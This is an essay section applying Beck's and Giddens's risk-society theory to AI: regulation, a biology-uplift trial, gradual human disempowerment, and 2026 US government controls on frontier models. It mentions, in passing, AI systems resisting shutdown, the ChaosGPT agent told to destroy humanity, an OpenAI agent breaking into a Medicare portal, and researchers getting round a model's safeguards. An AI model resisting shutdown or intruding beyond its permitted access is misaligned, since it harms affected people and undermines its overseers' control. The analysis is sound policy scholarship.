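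### Who bears the risk

Beck's best-known line is "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic", and he argued that risks eventually harm the people who profit from them too. Critics have long objected that this understates the importance of class. Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, argues that old inequalities have persisted or deepened, and that Beck reaches his conclusions by treating nuclear disaster as typical of risk. He also accuses Beck of failing to distinguish calculable risks from hypothetical dangers. Curran (2013), in *Risk society and the distribution of bads*, proposes the idea of "risk-class", since wealth largely determines who can move away from a hazard.

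The criticism applies more to the slogan than to the books. Beck's 1986 chapter also says that wealth accumulates at the top and risks at the bottom, and in 2006 he wrote that the first law of world risk society is that catastrophic risk follows the poor. He replied to Curran that class was "too soft" a category for such inequality, and that Curran had concentrated on risks to individuals and overlooked risks to whole systems. Giddens also acknowledged in 1990 that how exposed people are to risk is a large part of what privilege means. Still, neither man did much to measure who suffers which harms, and a theory that treats everyone as a potential victim helps little in deciding whom to protect first.

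Beck argues that inequality in a risk society depends on who can pass the dangers of their own decisions on to others. This fits AI well. For example, a company that replaces its call centre with a chatbot saves money, while its customers bear most of the effects of the chatbot's mistakes and the call centre staff lose their jobs.

### Regulating what nobody can calculate

Several governments propose to regulate AI according to risk. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sorts systems into risk levels from unacceptable to minimal. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, uses Giddens's idea of manufactured risk to criticize this approach. Regulators usually define risk as probability multiplied by impact. Fry argues that for some AI systems both are unknown, so calling the possible harms "risks" implies control over the future that regulators don't have.

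Fry too quickly classes catastrophes such as AI systems resisting shutdown as "unknown unknowns". Anyone who can describe a danger knows something about it, even without a probability. One of Fry's examples is ChaosGPT, an agent that a developer ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and told to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted messages on Twitter. The developer was deliberately demonstrating a danger people had already imagined. Fry also goes further than Giddens, who thought manufactured risk was hard to calculate but still called it risk.

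Fry is more convincing on how regulators choose their categories. The AI Act labels a system high-risk based on its use, such as hiring or border control, and Fry finds little explanation of how anyone estimated the probabilities. Even food inspectors, who have far more data, scored risks differently in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom under the same European rules. Categories also reflect the priorities of the people who draw them up. Fry mentions speech recognition that fails to understand some accents, and an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returned mostly pictures of black women. A regulator could still reasonably rank uses by potential harm without claiming to know the probabilities.

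Kusche reaches a similar conclusion using the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. Luhmann used "risk" for harm that people trace to their own decisions and "danger" for harm that reaches them from outside, including from other people's decisions. A company's decision can therefore be a risk for the company and a danger for its customers. Kusche argues that there are no data for calculating the wider social effects of AI, so experts have to rely on judgement. Calling the result a risk assessment gives it the authority of statistics and hides a political choice about whose values count.

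She also thought that AI had not yet set the people it affected against the decision-makers, as nuclear power had in Germany. That view was soon out of date, because in the year her chapter appeared, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months, partly over AI, and won limits on its use.

In *Risk Society and AI*, Følstad and Brandtzaeg apply Beck's theory directly to AI. They observe that developers and regulators mostly ask whether a single system is trustworthy, although some risks come from everyone using many systems at once. The experiments in which teams of AI agents did worse than a single agent support this observation. Følstad and Brandtzaeg also see AI as similar to the risks Beck described, because both spread globally, are hard to foresee, and lack clearly responsible parties. They recommend studying trustworthiness across society and sharing the research openly,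 so that the public can see that people are working on the risks.

Følstad and Brandtzaeg's short position paper lists resemblances, which cannot test a theory. They also write that Beck did not address AI, which is nearly right. In 2006 he mentioned it in passing, warning that artificial intelligence, genetic modification and communications technology could together weaken the state's monopoly on force. He was warning about deliberate attacks, which he distinguished from side effects, whereas Følstad and Brandtzaeg concentrate on unintended harms.

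### Measuring one danger

Many people worry that AI could help someone without training to make a biological weapon, and this risk has turned out to be partly measurable. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. The models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

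With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a meaningful effect. When the researchers pooled results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success somewhat or increased it substantially. This range is still far narrower than the ten-thousandfold disagreement in the insurance example, and it counts against the claim that nobody can calculate anything about AI risk. But the trial measured only one step towards an attack. The chance of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out and what stops them, which no trial can measure.

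The finding also becomes outdated quickly. The participants used models from mid-2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since, as the rising success rate of OpenAI's research agents suggests. A null result for one generation of models is weak evidence about the next, whereas a fire insurer can use last decade's records because houses burn much as they used to. Repeating the trial with newer models would at least show a trend, but each round takes months of laboratory work, and the models may be out of date before the results appear.

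## Who steers AI development, and how far

Giddens gave his own view of AI in a House of Lords debate on 24 July 2023 (*Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hansard, vol. 832). He mentioned neither the juggernaut nor manufactured risk, so applying those ideas to AI extends them beyond what he said in that speech.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google that spring to warn about the dangers of AI. Giddens said he did not wholly agree with Hinton that AI threatens humanity's existence, because the structure of science depends on social institutions, which machines cannot simply replace. But he thought that people and intelligent machines were gradually merging, and he did not see "much of a way back".

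Giddens expected tensions between Russia, China and the West to disrupt attempts to regulate AI. He said AI had been linked to war from its earliest days, claiming that the US research agency ARPA created it in response to Sputnik 2, which he thought had carried Yuri Gagarin. But Sputnik 2 carried a dog, in 1957, and Gagarin flew in 1961. Researchers had named the field at a workshop in 1956, two years before ARPA existed. The military connection is real, though, because ARPA paid for much of the early work.

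Giddens is right that a discovery becomes established when other researchers check it, journals publish it and universities teach it, and that a clever program cannot do all that alone. But a machine could be dangerous without replacing science. It might do great harm with knowledge scientists have already published. Scientific institutions might also survive while people played a smaller and smaller part in them.

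### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier book by Giddens for the idea that people influence the large social systems that shape their future, but they doubt that this influence will last. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people control them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. They think this dependence may matter more, although it is harder to notice because nobody has seen a society without it.

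In their example, shoppers can buy a cup of coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. States similarly need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and grant them rights. If AI did most of the work, wages would disappear, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to listen to its citizens.

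This could happen even if no AI system sought power. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not, and the winners could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People might at first grow richer while losing their say in how the economy runs. Kulveit and colleagues think people could later be unable to afford land, energy or food.

This is a bleaker picture than the juggernaut. Giddens thought people could steer modern institutions partly because they work inside them and can go on strike or refuse to fight. Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose that influence. They add that similar arguments apply to research. Giddens's point about science therefore offers less protection than he thought, because laboratories and journals could carry on with very few scientists.

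The nearest historical comparison is with states funded by oil. Many of them give their citizens little say, which supports the argument. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive when a government no longer needs its people's taxes, though Norway still needed its people to work. The argument also depends on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people still did a third of the work, employers and governments would still need them.

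### Utopian realism and the four reactions

Giddens thought people should keep trying to steer, and he called his method utopian realism. He argued that spreading the idea of a better future may help bring it about, as long as existing institutions could make the necessary changes. He took this condition from Marx but did not share Marx's faith in the working class, because the interests of oppressed groups often clash and beneficial changes often require power that only the privileged hold.

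For high-consequence risks, Giddens put reducing the danger above every other goal. Someone who campaigns on nuclear weapons without considering how rival governments will respond may feel virtuous while making war more likely. The same reasoning applied to AI would mean asking who would keep building during a pause. Governments could jointly limit the largest training runs and track advanced chips to check compliance. This comes closer to utopian realism than a call for everyone to stop, because governments already control exports of those chips, but it would still require rivals to trust each other's inspections.

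Giddens expected social movements to do much of the steering. He matched labour movements with capitalism, democratic movements with surveillance, peace movements with military power and ecological movements with industry. The screenwriters who won limits on AI in 2023 fit the labour category, but no movement of comparable size has formed around AI as a whole.

Many people don't try to steer AI development at all. Giddens distinguishes four reactions to high-consequence risk, all of which occur with AI. One is pragmatic acceptance, which means concentrating on daily tasks because the larger danger seems beyond anyone's control. In his Lords speech, Giddens described schools and universities struggling to make sure that students had written their own work. A teacher can redesign an exam to address that problem without having any opinion on human extinction. Giddens thought pragmatic acceptance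 often concealed deep anxiety.

Sustained optimism is a continuing faith in reason and science despite the dangers. Another speaker in the debate mentioned 1,000 technologists who had said that month that AI was a force for good, and recalled that more than 1,000 had called for a moratorium in March (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The March signatories were closer to radical engagement, Giddens's term for mobilising against a danger in the belief that action can reduce it. Their open letter asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading company paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

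Cynical pessimism dulls anxiety with humour or world-weariness. LBC's *House of Lords could be replaced by bots with ‘higher productivity’* (2023) reports Lord Londesborough's joke, in the same debate, that "peer bots" might replace the Lords at lower running costs. He went on to raise concerns, so he was not really a cynic. Sam Altman came closer in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, when he joked that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

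Altman and Musk are hard to place under any one of these attitudes, which fits Giddens's account. He expected people to move between attitudes, and thought that even indifferent people would have periods of active engagement.

### The people behind the engine

Describing AI development as a runaway engine can hide the people who make the decisions. Giddens invites this criticism when he writes of high-consequence risks that "no specific individuals or groups are responsible for them". He also asks how far "we" can steer, by which he means humanity as a whole, but particular people order data centres and approve the release of models. If AI seems to follow a path of its own, its builders' choices look inevitable and nobody has to defend them. Shirtliff's complaint that *Runaway World* hardly mentions corporate power was an early version of this objection.

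Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, name some of the people and companies steering AI, though they do not discuss Giddens. They describe AI as the infrastructure of a political project that would let a small elite escape its obligations to democratic society. Their central figure is Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir and backed OpenAI. He also wrote a preface for *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book that imagined wealthy, mobile people using technology to escape taxation. Gane and Burrows cite Palantir's contract with Britain's National Health Service, initially worth £330 million, and a $30 million contract for an American immigration enforcement system. They argue that public bodies come to depend on such systems before democratic oversight catches up.

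The contracts are better evidence than the book. Gane and Burrows call Thiel and his circle "architects" of the project, but concede that they trace shared ideas without showing that those ideas caused anything. In his preface, Thiel describes AI as centralising and friendly to the state, and he prefers cryptocurrency. A study of one investor also explains little about Google or the Chinese laboratories. But every contract has a buyer and a seller who could have refused to sign, so the contracts do show that AI does not spread by itself.

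Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general case against the idea that technology drives itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that people and organisations can keep control of AI, as they have with electricity and the internet. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because someone has to turn each new method into a product and users then have to change how they work. Factories took nearly forty years to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

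Safety concerns also slow adoption. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors having spotted sepsis first. Narayanan and Kapoor think failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, and that each delay gives people another chance to intervene.

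Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits hospitals better than it fits the Medicare breach. Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), says that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. But OpenAI's agent broke into the portal while the company was using the agent internally. Narayanan and Kapoor could count internal use as deployment, but then harm can occur before customers or regulators have a chance to object. *AI is not normal technology* argues more broadly that even if AI's effects were gradual at first, this would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies.

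Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Giddens than the title of their essay "AI as Normal Technology" suggests. They say that powerful technologies have social effects nobody can predict, and note that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers. They differ from him mainly in how much they expect people to achieve by intervening.

Giddens's four institutional dimensions partly answer the charge that he hides the decision-makers, though he never applied them to AI this way. In capitalism, the push for AI comes from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and from their investors. In industry, it comes from chip makers such as Nvidia and data centre owners such as Amazon. Public agencies promote AI surveillance by buying systems to track people. Governments also want AI for war. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes an almost year-long feud between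 the Trump administration and Anthropic, which had tried to insist on safeguards for military uses of its model Claude.

Naming the parties behind each of Giddens's four dimensions does not show how much each one matters or which of them could have stopped. A company may even use the dimensions as an excuse, saying that its rivals and the army would have gone ahead without it, much as Altman argued to Musk in 2015 that someone would build AI anyway. Giddens explains why so many people are pushing development forward at once, but he leaves open what any one of them owes to the people who get hurt.

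### Government action in 2026

Governments can try to influence the pace of AI development, its direction, or access to its products. American authorities made several such attempts in 2026, with different results.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models from all users, days after unveiling them. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the ban came after researchers at Amazon, the company's main cloud provider, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that let the model search for software weaknesses and possibly exploit them. By 1 July, Fable 5 was widely available again, but Mythos 5 was open only to American organisations with government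 approval. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to approved customers at the administration's request.

The government therefore controlled access within days. It had no comparable control over the pace or direction of development, since banning the use of a finished model does not stop a company from training the next one. The ban may have affected pace indirectly. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals.

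The rule the government was following is less clear. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were taking over decisions Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made, although a White House official denied that the White House approves releases. The president's executive order in June had proposed a voluntary framework for vetting models for up to 30 days before release, and a Just Security analysis notes that the order disclaims mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in August without publishing it, and in October Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found that it was still unclear which models it covered.

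Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes interventions in particular companies, made without clear rules. Transformer's commentator suspected that the June order was meant more to punish Anthropic than to address a danger. That is a guess about motives, but secrecy makes it hard to rule out. Giddens wrote of human beings driving the juggernaut "collectively", but few people had any part in these decisions.

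A US chip rule that took effect on 19 November aimed to slow Chinese AI development. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The United States now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published by The Business Times the same month, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas chips entirely.

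The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect. Even if it works, it will slow some Chinese companies without slowing American ones or changing what either group builds. It also can't restrict models that people have already downloaded, which is one reason *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Giddens expected geopolitical rivalry to disrupt regulation. In this case rivalry led to some regulation, though a rule that one country writes to restrain another is very different from a common rule for both.

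New York and Illinois have focused on getting information from AI developers. According to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from 1 January 2027 large AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, although such a breach might not meet New York's definition of a critical incident. An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these large developers, beginning in 2028.

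Neither law limits how fast companies develop AI or who can use it. The laws could affect the direction of development if companies change their plans because outsiders will see them, which would be reflexivity working as regulators hope. The penalties are a weak incentive, since New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. Bad publicity or a customer's reaction to a critical audit might cost a company far more.

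### What could count against partial control

All of these measures fit Giddens's claim that people can steer "to some extent", but the claim doesn't predict how well they will work. It would hold if the chip rule slowed Moonshot, since people would then have some control, and it would also hold if Moonshot found other chips and carried on as before, since their control would then be limited.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar problem, and concede that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological". They defend it by pointing out that people who expect superintelligence in the near future reject it. Giddens could likewise answer that his claim rules out two views that people hold: Marx's belief that humanity can master what it has made, and the popular belief that nobody can stop AI. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models is evidence against the second view, at least where access to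 AI is concerned. Evidence for Marx's view would be much harder to produce. Even if governments agreed to halt AI at some level of ability, and succeeded for decades without serious side effects, Giddens could say that he was describing modern institutions as a whole, and that control over one technology does not amount to control over them all.

Smaller claims are easier to test. If the rule cuts Moonshot off from its overseas chips and the company still releases a major model every six months, the rule has failed to control its pace. From 2028, researchers could look for models that companies delayed or altered because of an Illinois audit. If labour's share of American GDP fell from 60% to 20% and ordinary voters kept as much influence as before, that would seriously weaken Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

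These tests also have a weakness, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy. Moonshot might take a year to finish its next model because it lacks chips, or because the model is harder to build. Comparing Moonshot with Chinese laboratories that never relied on overseas data centres would help to distinguish between these explanations.
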